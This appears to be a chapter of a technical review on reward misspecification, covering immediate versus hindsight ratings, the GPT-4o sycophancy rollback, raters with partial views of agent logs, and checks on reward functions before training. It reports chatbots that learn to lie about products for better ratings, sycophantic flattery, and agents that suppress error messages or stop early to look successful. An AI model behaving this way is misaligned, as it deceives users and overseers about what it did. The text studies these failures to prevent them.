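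For the comparison task, Wang, Wang and colleagues gave the process reward only when the outcome was correct. A correct pick earns 1 plus a bonus if the critique resembles one written by a person, and a wrong pick earns nothing, however good the critique. This improved both accuracy and critiques over rewarding the pick alone. Under this rule, a model can't earn anything for the means without achieving the end, but it also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. That matters little when a guess is right half the time. On tasks like those of Hu and colleagues, where most groups may contain no success, the agent would have almost nothing to learn from.

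## Assistants rated before the consequences are known

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem as soon as the model has written it, but someone who asks which television to buy, or whether to confront a relative, finds out days or months later whether the advice was good. If a developer asks for a rating at the end of the conversation, the person can only rate the result they expect. The rating is therefore an estimate of value, as it is when a rater prefers a game clip that ends near the key.

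Unlike a game-playing agent, an assistant can talk to its rater. It can raise the rater's estimate of how well things will turn out by giving better advice or by making the rater more optimistic, and the second is often easier.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, put this formally. Let z be the person's state of mind after the conversation, and U(s, z) the benefit they can expect if the world is in state s and they act on what they now think. In simplified notation, the two possible ratings are

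$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(z)}\,[U(s,z)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\,[U(s,z)]$$

Here b(z) is what the person believes about the world after the conversation, and P is what a separate simulator predicts. The conversation affects both ratings through the person's decision, but it also affects the foresight rating through the world the person imagines.

In one of their examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. Buying a suitable television scores the lowest price of any suitable one divided by the price paid, buying an unsuitable one scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer buys nothing, so both the expected and actual scores are 0. If it falsely claims that a television qualifies, the customer may expect as much as 1 but gets −1. The lie therefore rates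 up to one point higher than the truth at the checkout, but one point lower after delivery.

### Televisions, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues built three advice tasks: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. Each case had three options, each with a price and eight features, some of them unspecified. The chatbot saw all the details, but the customer had to ask for them. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, who talked to the chatbots of two competing shops and picked the better service. Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training.

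In one condition, the customer chose right after the conversations. In the other, called partial hindsight, the customer first made a decision and learned whether the purchase met the requirement. Liang and colleagues trained the chatbot with two standard methods, PPO, which uses a reward model fitted to the comparisons, and DPO, which fits the chatbot to the comparisons directly. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

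| Method | Feedback | Average rating | Average actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable. Buying nothing would have been better for them, yet their ratings were almost perfect. PPO, which keeps producing new answers and rewarding the best-rated ones, did more damage than DPO. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and worsened the actual result in the restaurant and course tasks.

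All this training used a simulated customer, so Liang and colleagues also tested two finished chatbots (Llama-3-8B, trained with DPO) on 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the chatbots using prepared questions and answers, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and a return counted as regret.

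| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual result | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A company that asks for feedback at the end of a chat sees the first row, which gives it no reason to prefer either chatbot.

In these experiments, the early rating put the error into the training signal, and the customers ended up worse off. The setup partly explains the size of the harm, though. The customers couldn't look up a product anywhere else, so the chatbot had nearly complete control over what they expected. The participants also spent no money of their own, and a strict requirement such as 8K resolution makes it clearer than in most purchases whether the product met the customer's needs.

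### Consequences from a simulator

Collecting better ratings by letting people act on bad advice would be slow and sometimes unethical, so Liang and colleagues have a language model simulate the outcome and show it to the rater. This works because the simulator doesn't read the conversation, so a false claim about a television that can change what the customer buys has no effect on the simulator's description of the television.

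The method can work even if the simulator is fairly unreliable. Suppose that 80% of the time the simulator correctly reports whether a product is suitable, whatever the chatbot has claimed. When no product is suitable, a lie that leads to a purchase earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average, and the truth still earns 0. Random errors shrink the gap between good and bad advice without reversing it, as long as the simulator is right more than half the time. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator in the experiment with the small chatbot's own model, the average result with PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

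Consistent errors are more dangerous. If the simulator wrongly assumes that every television of a certain brand has 8K resolution, the chatbot gets more reward by steering customers to that brand. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulator's predictions, since it can't influence them, but it can still exploit an existing mistake. Their tasks hardly test this, because predicting the outcome takes little more than checking a list of features. Predicting what happens after someone confronts a relative is much harder.

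Partial hindsight also has its own gap, because waiting for the consequences doesn't reveal what the chatbot left out. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and confirmed that the racks were adjustable, but never learned about the cheaper model. The scoring rule gives this purchase 770/950, or 0.81, instead of 1.

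### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that reached users on April 24 and 25 and that OpenAI had to withdraw within days. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' immediate ratings, given through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

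OpenAI's tests before the launch had mostly looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). The company launched the model based on the user data. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a rollback that took about 24 hours.

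OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In its later account, it was more cautious about the cause. The update had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

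Some of this fits the pattern of rewarding a means. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a plan for quitting a job is predicting that the plan will turn out well, and might take the rating back a month later. But people also give a thumbs-up because they enjoy a compliment, and later events may not change their minds about that. In that case the rating is a poor measure because it leaves out other things the user cares about, such as honesty. The newsletter Interconnects suggested another likely cause, that the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. If so, having a second person rate the answer could reduce the flattery, with no need to wait for the consequences. OpenAI's accounts give no figures that would distinguish between these explanations. The episode is good evidence that rewarding approval can do harm at scale, but weaker evidence that the harm came from raters failing to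 foresee consequences.

A later signal isn't necessarily a better one. According to The Decoder, which summarises a New York Times investigation, ChatGPT's managers had made daily and weekly return rates their key measures of success. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the investigation's report that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone raised concerns, but the company overruled them when A/B tests showed users coming back. A return visit happens after the advice has had some time to work, but people may return because the advice helped or because they enjoy talking to the chatbot.

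Even if users are asked the right question after the consequences have arrived, their ratings will miss any harm they never notice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions got more thumbs-up than average. Approval was well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values on the assistant's advice, for example by sending a message it had drafted and regretting it. Regret was often one of the signs used to identify these cases, which partly explains the low approval. Where users had adopted false beliefs, approval was above average. Most of them still believed what the assistant had confirmed, so they had no reason to change their rating.

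### Delay and influence

The danger depends on how much of the result is still unknown when the person gives the rating, and on how far the assistant can shift their expectations. A made-up calculation shows how the two combine. Suppose that overselling an option makes the result worse by 1 but leads the person to expect it to be better by m. At the time of the rating they have seen a share k of the result and must forecast the rest. Overselling then changes the rating by

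$$(1-k)\,m-k$$

Right after the conversation, k is 0, and overselling raises the rating if the assistant has any influence. Once half of the result is known, overselling raises the rating only if m is above 1, and once 90% is known, only if m is above 9. If the assistant has no influence, m is 0 and overselling never raises the rating, however early it is given. An early estimate that the agent can't inflate by persuasion, such as a fixed formula for chess positions, avoids this problem, though it can still conflate means with ends.

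Liang and colleagues also calculate how long a rater has to wait. If the rater sees N steps of consequences, the later steps can change the comparison between two assistants by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

times the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward in one step. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting 50 steps reduces this to about 0.05. With 0.99, it is still about 60 after 50 steps, and reaching 0.05 takes more than 750. The more the distant future matters to someone, the longer an honest rating takes.

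### What waiting costs

*FutureWorld* (2026) shows that training on real delayed outcomes is possible when they are easy to record. Agents estimate the probability of future events, and the system stores each forecast and assigns the reward once the outcome is known. Business decisions are harder to train on this way because their effects overlap. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), a language model buys fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. If the model fails to deliver a full order, the customer may order less for weeks. Training on daily scores for restocking single items raised those scores but lowered the 90-day profit, because the items share delivery fees and cash.

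Bansal and colleagues then trained Qwen3.8-27B on the final profit. They restored a saved morning between day 60 and day 85, let the model continue from there to the end four times, and gave a reward of 1 to each continuation that made more profit than an earlier run from the same morning. In 8 of 16 groups, all four continuations got the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from them. On a business it hadn't seen, the trained model lost an average of $4,495 a quarter, compared with $5,984 before training. The $1,489 difference has a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be chance. The model did reverse its decisions to protect customers from shortfalls less often, 1.0 times a quarter instead of 5.8.

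Even this reward includes a forecast. The accounts close on day 89, so the final profit includes a deduction for orders that dissatisfied customers are likely to withhold over the next 28 days. A fixed formula calculates this estimate from the records, and the agent can't improve it with a persuasive note.

Late results are also noisy, because a sound recommendation can end badly through bad luck. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) points out that feedback based only on what happened doesn't show whether the agent could have anticipated it. The cause may also be hard to trace. In the wholesale simulation, nine leading models connected falling orders with their own earlier shortfalls in only 69 of the 323 quarters when those shortfalls were reducing orders.

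With people, separating the effect of advice from other influences requires a control group. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with health, work or relationships, and the rest discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about three quarters of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. They gave its effect on how they felt a rating about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than those who hadn't followed it. The gap was just as large among people who had followed suggestions about their hobbies, and well-being at follow-up was no better in the group that had discussed problems. Without the hobby group for comparison, a developer who used these delayed ratings as a reward would conclude that the personal advice had worked.

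## Raters who see only part of what the agent did

The cheaper dishwasher was already on sale when the shopper rated the chatbot, but the shopper never learned about it. With delayed feedback, by contrast, the result doesn't exist yet when the person gives a rating. A rater who can't see an existing result has to guess it from whatever is visible. An agent trained on such ratings may gain more by improving what the rater sees than by improving the result.

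Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early case in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by judging videos of it. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's position the hand seemed to be holding it.

### What training maximises

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees an observation of the agent's run, such as a log file, instead of the states themselves. Several runs can produce the same log, so the rater assigns each a probability and judges the log by the average return under those probabilities. The probability that the rater prefers one log to another is given by the usual formula, σ of the difference in returns, but with these averages in place of the true returns. The rater is guessing what happened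 during the run, rather than what will happen after a clip, as in Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return.

The standard learner takes each choice as a judgement of what really happened. If a state always produces the same observation, then with unlimited data the learner gives a run *s* the return

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'} B\big(s'\mid o(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

up to a constant. Here o(s) is the log that the run leaves, B is the rater's belief about which run s′ left it, and G is the true return. Training on G_obs then produces the agent whose runs look best on average.

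### A silent installation

In one of the paper's examples, an assistant has installed Python and can try to install NumPy, a numerical library for Python. Suppose the attempt succeeds half the time, a success is worth 5 and a failure is worth −1. By default the installer logs only errors, so a success leaves the same log as stopping after Python. A verbose setting confirms the success, but the human dislikes the long output, which lowers the value of a success to 4.

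Let *p* be the rater's trust, the probability the rater assigns to NumPy being installed when the log shows nothing after Python. The table omits the reward for Python, which is the same in every row.

| After installing Python, the agent | True return | Apparent return | With p = 0.9 | With p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 0 | 5p | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| installs NumPy quietly | 2 | 2.5p − 0.5 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
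| installs NumPy verbosely | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Installing quietly is best for the human, but stopping looks better to the rater at every level of trust, because it leaves the same silent log as a successful quiet installation and never risks an error message. The agent learns to stop if the rater's trust is above 0.3 and to install verbosely if it is below 0.3. Lang and colleagues trained agents on simulated choices with various levels of trust and penalties for verbose output, and all but four agents behaved as this calculation predicts.

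Matching the rater's trust to the agent's current behavior doesn't solve the problem, because training then changes that behavior. If the agent always installs quietly, silence always means success, so the rater's trust should be 1. But stopping then looks worth 5, so training teaches the agent to stop. Once the agent always stops, the rater's trust should be 0, which makes the verbose installation look best. A rater who reasons perfectly and knows which policy produced each log would give a silent log full credit if the agent installs and none if it stops. Apparent and true average returns would then agree, but few real raters know that much about the agent.

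### Looking better and paying to be seen

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained agent with the best possible one. They measure how much the rater overestimates an agent's runs on average (E⁺) and how much they underestimate them (E⁻).

- **Deceptive inflation:** the trained agent has a higher E⁺ than the best agent, and its runs look better.
- **Overjustification:** the trained agent has a lower E⁻ than the best agent, and its true return is lower.

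They prove that when observations are deterministic, an agent that looks optimal but isn't shows at least one of these failures, compared with a truly optimal agent that doesn't look optimal. An agent's apparent average return minus its true average return equals E⁺ − E⁻. The agent that only looks optimal has a higher apparent return than the truly optimal agent and a lower true return, so its difference is larger. It must therefore have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both.

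Choosing the verbose installation at a trust of 0.1 is overjustification. The rater would have underestimated the quiet installation by 2.25 on average, and the agent gives up 0.5 of true return to prevent this. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting on what got done and leaves no time to plan.

Stopping at a trust of 0.9 is deceptive inflation because the rater overestimates it by 4.5. The definition doesn't require an intent to deceive. Under the paper's results, this case also counts as overjustification, because the rater slightly underestimates the quiet installation and doesn't underestimate stopping at all. But an agent that does nothing and reports nothing isn't really justifying itself too much, so the second definition covers more than its name suggests.

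The theorem describes the form of the failure, but not how large or common it is. The rater's beliefs are an assumption of the model, so the example is evidence about the harm a restricted view can do, but doesn't establish how often real raters trust a log that shows no errors.

### When the true return can be recovered

A learner that knows the rater's beliefs can do better, because it can credit each choice to what the rater thought had happened. Lang and colleagues work out how much the choices then reveal. The true return remains uncertain by a constant, which doesn't matter, and by any function G′ that meets two conditions:

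1. G′ is a sum of rewards for the states in a run.
2. For every possible log, G′ averages to zero under the rater's beliefs.

Adding such a G′ to the true return doesn't change any of the rater's choices, so the choices determine the return, up to the constant, if and only if the only such G′ is zero.

In the NumPy example, three other runs leave logs that the rater can't misread. In the first, the agent does nothing. In the second, it tries to install NumPy without Python and fails. In the third, it installs Python but then fails to install NumPy. The difference between the first two returns is the penalty for a failure, and adding this penalty back to the third gives the return for Python alone. At a trust of 0.9, the silent log is worth 4.5 more than Python alone, so the learner divides 4.5 by 0.9 to get NumPy's value, 5. When the learner used the correct beliefs, the trained agent installed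 NumPy quietly at a trust of both 0.9 and 0.1.

In a companion example, the rater's choices don't settle what the return is. The agent installs the drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. It can suppress error messages, but a successful installation produces the same message either way. Suppose a success is worth 10 and the rater thinks the agent was equally likely to have suppressed errors or not. A reward of 10 for both kinds of success fits the rater's choices, but so does a reward of 20 for success with suppression and 0 for success without it. An agent trained on the second reward function learns to hide its errors.

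Across four settings of the two examples, the standard learner never produced the best policy, while the learner given the rater's beliefs did so three times. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these three successes to luck, because the return was still ambiguous. The tests were also favourable, because the learner received the simulated rater's exact choice probabilities. Lang and colleagues also prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the return.

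### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré describe the rater's belief as a list of features and how strongly each seems to be present, because nobody assigns probabilities to every possible history of a computer. The rater's feedback is the sum of these strengths, each weighted by how much the rater likes or dislikes the feature. The true return applies the same weights to the features that are actually present.

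In one of their examples, a rater judges blocks of code for security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block has a security flaw that the rater misses. If the rater notices no flaws in the other blocks, the feedback contains no information about flaws, and a reward function that rewards them fits it perfectly. Adding one block with a flaw that the rater notices is enough to show how the rater scores flaws. Suppose the rater gives 2 to valid code that seems safe and −3 to valid code with a visible flaw. The learner infers that a flaw lowers the score by 5 and can correct the misjudged block's score from 2 to −3.

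In general, the return is recoverable if the true features of every possible run are a weighted sum of the features the rater believed were present in different observations. The rater can make mistakes but has to notice each kind of problem at least sometimes. The learner also has to know which features the rater believed were present in each observation, which is a demanding requirement. Lang and Forré relax it by proving that a substitute model of the rater also works if it can express every combination of true return and feedback that the correct model can, and leaves no ambiguity about the return. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a language model, perhaps prompted to think like a typical human rater, but they present this idea as speculative and don't test it.

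### When the learner can't see either

In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study a setting where the learner, rather than the rater, lacks information. A chatbot, for example, receives a user's words and clicks but not the user's goals. The learner estimates the hidden states with a model it has learned from data, then fits a reward to people's choices. Zolnouri and Cayci assume that these choices follow the true reward under correct beliefs about the hidden states, so raters are not misled by what a log leaves out.

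Their bound on the error in the learned reward has three parts. The first shrinks as people make more comparisons. The second comes from errors in the estimated states, and more comparisons don't remove it. The third comes from a correction that keeps the calculation stable.

To keep errors in the estimated states from building up over time, they assume that

$$(1-k)(4-3m)<1$$

where *k* is the smallest overlap between the probable next states of any two states, and *m* is the smallest overlap between their probable observations (0 means none and 1 means identical). If m is 0.5, then k has to be above 0.6, so any two states must lead to largely the same places. A failed installation that stays failed and a working one that stays working have no overlap, and the condition can't hold. It is sufficient rather than necessary, so a learner might still manage, but the guarantee doesn't cover lasting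 hidden results like those in the software examples.

### Differences that are there to see but easy to miss

A rater may have the whole answer on the screen and still not notice what is wrong with it. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) assumes that the log-odds of a choice (the logarithm of the probability of picking one answer divided by that of picking the other) are

$$\eta+a\,\Delta$$

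Here Δ is how much better the first answer is on full reflection, *a* is how much of this difference the rater notices, and η is the rater's bias towards one answer for other reasons, such as its position or format. With η = 0, the rater picks the better answer 60% of the time both when the difference is small but clear (Δ = 0.4, *a* = 1) and when it is large but hard to notice (Δ = 4, *a* = 0.1), so the standard learner treats both differences as small.

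Raters' partial view can reverse a ranking even when most of them are right about each pair. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%. The standard method ranks B above A, because B's advantage over C is obvious while A's is hidden. No set of scores can reproduce all three figures. Scores that fit the A–B and B–C figures would predict that raters prefer A to C 92% of the time, not 60%.

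Xing proves that choices alone can't separate reward, attention and lean, so collecting more choices doesn't settle which explanation is right. Even if attention is known and there is no lean, a learner needs more choices when the rater is less attentive. To identify the better of two answers that differ by 1 with at most a 5% chance of error, it needs at least 4 choices if a = 1 and at least 325 if a = 0.1.

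Xing looked for this pattern in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was of a kind that no set of scores can reproduce. Chance alone would produce about 2.5%, and would produce a share as high as 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The misfit is small, and it weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. It could also come from pooling different questions and voters, so it is only weak evidence for inattention.

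Response times might help to tell a close comparison from a difficult one. In an experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, but people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Someone who doesn't suspect a hidden flaw may answer quickly and wrongly, but the experiment didn't test this because both bars were in plain view.

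### A sign or a means?

An event is a means if it makes the end more likely whether or not the rater sees it. Capturing the queen in chess, for example, would bring a player closer to winning even if nobody were watching. An event that only changes what the rater believes is a sign. A missing error message is a sign, since CUDA is just as broken without the message as with it. Rewarding a sign is not conflation, although the cause is similar, because the rater guesses an unknown result from what usually goes with it.

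| What the rater sees | Does it help if nobody sees it? | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hand in front of the ball | no | rewards a sign |
| No error message, because the agent suppressed it | no | rewards a sign |
| Long confirmation that NumPy is installed | no | rewards a sign |
| Code with no flaw that the rater can find | no | rewards a sign |
| Drivers installed, then silence | yes, CUDA needs them | a means, but not overpaid |
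| Python installed, then silence | yes, NumPy needs it | pays a means as an end |

In the CUDA example, a rater who thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely gives the log with only the drivers an apparent return of −2, although the drivers alone are worth 1. Suspicion makes the rater undervalue this means. The trusting rater in the NumPy example overvalues the means, adding 4.5 to a log that shows Python and nothing after it, but adding nothing to an empty log. The agent has to install Python to get the 4.5, and then has no reason to go on to NumPy.

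Even this case differs from conflation as Marklund and colleagues define it. The 4.5 comes from the rater's guess that NumPy is already installed. Having Python is worth only 2 to an agent that acts well from there, because the installation may still fail. The 4.5 would disappear if the rater could inspect the computer. But a rater who prefers game clips that end near the key can already see where the agent is, so seeing more would not stop that rater from rewarding the ladder.

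## Checks that can be made before training

Better raters won't remove every rewarded means, so a designer should also examine the reward function itself before training an agent on it. Some checks can be done by hand in an afternoon, while others require thousands of attempts by an attacking program. The quicker checks are worth doing first, partly because they test directly for rewarded means, while most of the longer ones test for any kind of cheating.

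### Listing the payments

The designer can list everything that adds or subtracts reward and ask whether anyone would want each item if it led to nothing else. Winning a chess game passes this check, but capturing a queen, running a test, taking a step along the path to the house and going a minute without hand-washing all fail it.

An item that fails may still be worth rewarding, as rising air was for the glider, but only if something prevents the agent from collecting that reward indefinitely instead of pursuing the goal. For example, the agent may be able to collect the reward only once, or the reward may be part of a potential-based shaping term.

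A learned reward function has no list of what it rewards, but the designer can still run it on chosen situations, such as a player standing on the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge for a hundred steps, and check the total reward.

### Can the agent earn as much without the end?

For a small task, a linear program answers this exactly. Let μ(s, a) be the share of time steps, in the long run, on which the agent is in state s and takes action a. *Large Scale Markov Decision Processes with Changing Rewards* (2019) gives the standard form, written here with the proxy reward:

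$$\max_{\mu}\ \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\hat r(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_a \mu(s',a)\ \text{ for every } s',\qquad \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)=1,\qquad \mu\ge 0$$

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. The first constraint means that the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it. The designer solves the program once as it stands and once with the share of time spent at the intended end fixed at zero. If the two maxima are equal, some policy that is best under the proxy never reaches the intended end.

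In a made-up example, a software agent fixes one bug after another and earns a reward of 10 for each fix. An edit fixes the bug with probability 0.2 if the agent has just run the tests, and 0.05 otherwise. After a failed edit, the agent has to run the tests again to get the higher probability. Running them twice in a row doesn't raise it further. The designer also gives a reward of b for every test run.

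Let x be the share of steps spent on blind edits, y the share on edits after a test, and z the share on pointless reruns. Each edit after a test needs one useful test run, which takes another y. Each fix takes one step before the next bug arrives, so fixes take 0.05x + 0.2y. The shares add up to 1:

$$1.05x+2.2y+z=1$$

The average proxy reward is b(y + z) + 10(0.05x + 0.2y), or

$$0.5x+(b+2)\,y+b\,z$$

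An agent with a single budget does best by spending all of it on whatever gives the most reward per unit. Blind editing gives 0.5/1.05, or about 0.48, alternating tests and edits gives (b + 2)/2.2, and pointless reruns give b. If the time at the end is fixed at zero, the agent can make no edits, only reruns.

| Payment per test run (b) | Proxy average, rerunning forever | Proxy average, testing and editing | Bugs fixed per 100 steps by the best agent |
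|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.91 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.36 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.82 | 0 |

The agent stops fixing bugs when the reward for the means exceeds about 1.67. This threshold is lower for harder bugs. If both chances of a fix fall to a quarter, the threshold drops to about 0.48, and a reward of 1, which was harmless before, stops the agent from fixing anything. The designer should therefore repeat the calculation for the hardest tasks in the training set, where property P1 is strongest.

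The proxy may be flawed even if the two maxima differ. The best agent may reach the end but take rewarded detours on the way, so the designer should also check how often it gets there. The standard program also assumes that the agent's starting point stops mattering in the long run under every policy. The bug example breaks this assumption harmlessly, since the agent can get from any state to any other. In a task with traps, the program might select a loop that the agent can't reach. *Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency* (2024) gives a larger program, with extra variables, for the general case.

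According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), the computing time grows only polynomially with the length of the task's description. But a description of an Atari game that lists every state would be far too long. For games like this, the designer has to think of a suspicious loop and compare its average proxy reward per step with that of a run that plays the game as intended. To do this for the boat-racing game CoastRunners, OpenAI would have had to anticipate that a boat could circle in a lagoon and repeatedly hit targets as they reappeared.

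### Nineteen papers on self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied checks of this kind to 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving. The sample included every such publication they found at leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from respected venues on driving. They studied ten closely, mostly by writing to the researchers, because only one of the ten described its task completely.

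They propose eight checks. Four identify a fault:

- The reward includes unsafe shaping.
- It ranks two drives differently from the way people would.
- It tolerates more risk than people do.
- It contains a loophole that an agent can learn.

The other four are warnings: a missing consideration, one counted twice, a reward tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete description.

Thirteen of the 19 publications rewarded ways of driving as well as results, and another two arguably did. The rewarded behaviours included staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, not changing lanes and steering straight. Nobody wants these for their own sake, and each is bad driving in some situation. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the 13 were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely, and none of the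 eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

The ranking check compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven ranked the car that crashes above the one that stays parked.

The risk check asks how often a car may crash before the reward function favours leaving it parked. Let p be the probability of arriving safely, with a crash halfway as the only alternative. The two options are equal when

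$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{arrive}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

where G is the total reward. Suppose a reward function pays 10 per kilometre, a trip is 10 kilometres long and a crash costs 20. A crash halfway then earns 50 − 20 = 30, which beats the 0 for staying parked. If the designer raises the cost of a crash to 150, the crashed trip earns −100 and a safe one still earns 100, so p is one half. That is one safe trip for every crashed one, or a crash every 15 kilometres. To demand 100,000 kilometres per crash, the penalty would have to be about a million, or 10,000 times the reward for a whole trip.

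Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 would be acceptable. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is rough, because Knox and colleagues got it by multiplying the teenage crash rate by an estimated 37 for alcohol. One of the nine reward functions was written for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

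In the made-up example, the crash scores higher because the reward function rewards kilometres that matter only if the passenger arrives. The test would give the same result if the crash penalty were simply too small. Raising the penalty may teach an agent that still drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true size as the agent improves.

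The audit is good evidence of how the problem arises, at least for hand-written rewards in one field, but weaker evidence of harm. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the trained cars, perhaps because designers had already removed them by tuning the reward. All eight research teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This removes the loopholes an agent finds during tuning, but not those a better agent would find later.

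*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive way of validating driving rewards other than the eight checks. It argues, however, that some of them are impractical to do by hand, because nobody can work through every situation in which a driving reward might encourage bad behaviour.

### Asking people to rank whole runs

The ranking check can be extended from two drives to many. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) defines a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's. It doesn't require the true reward, and potential-based shaping doesn't affect it. In a study with 11 practitioners, participants picked reward functions that produced good policies 41% more often when they saw the coefficient. Designing a reward this way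 is still laborious, and participants in a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), went through 40 rounds of changes.

Whether the coefficient exposes a rewarded means depends on which runs people rank. If the agent picks up the key once and then heads for the door in every run, a reward for holding the key may still produce the right ranking. The set therefore has to include a run in which the agent holds the key and stays put. The runs should also be complete, so that people don't have to predict the rest.

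### Distances between reward functions

A more mathematical approach measures how far apart two reward functions are. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC. It first converts each reward function to a standard form in which any potential-based shaping cancels. It then takes the correlation ρ between the two over a chosen sample of transitions:

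$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small enough distance guarantees a small loss from training on one reward function instead of the other.

The distance between a proxy and the true reward may have to be very small to rule out harm. In the three-state model with M = 20, an average wait of 15 steps, and a sample in which the agent arrives in each state equally often, the proxy with 10% of value mixed in is at a distance of 0.038 and does no harm, while the one with 15% is at 0.059 and produces the worst possible policy. Most people would call both an excellent match. The theorem still holds because its bound multiplies the distance by 1/(1 − γ), which is huge for a far-sighted agent, and by a factor that grows if the trained agent makes some transition much more often than the sample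 does, as a parked agent does by repeating one transition forever.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions that take the environment's transitions into account. A STARC distance is zero only if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. It gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, so a large distance guarantees that some change of policy is good under one reward function and bad under the other. EPIC gives no such guarantee. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random tasks with 32 states, the correlation with the actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC.

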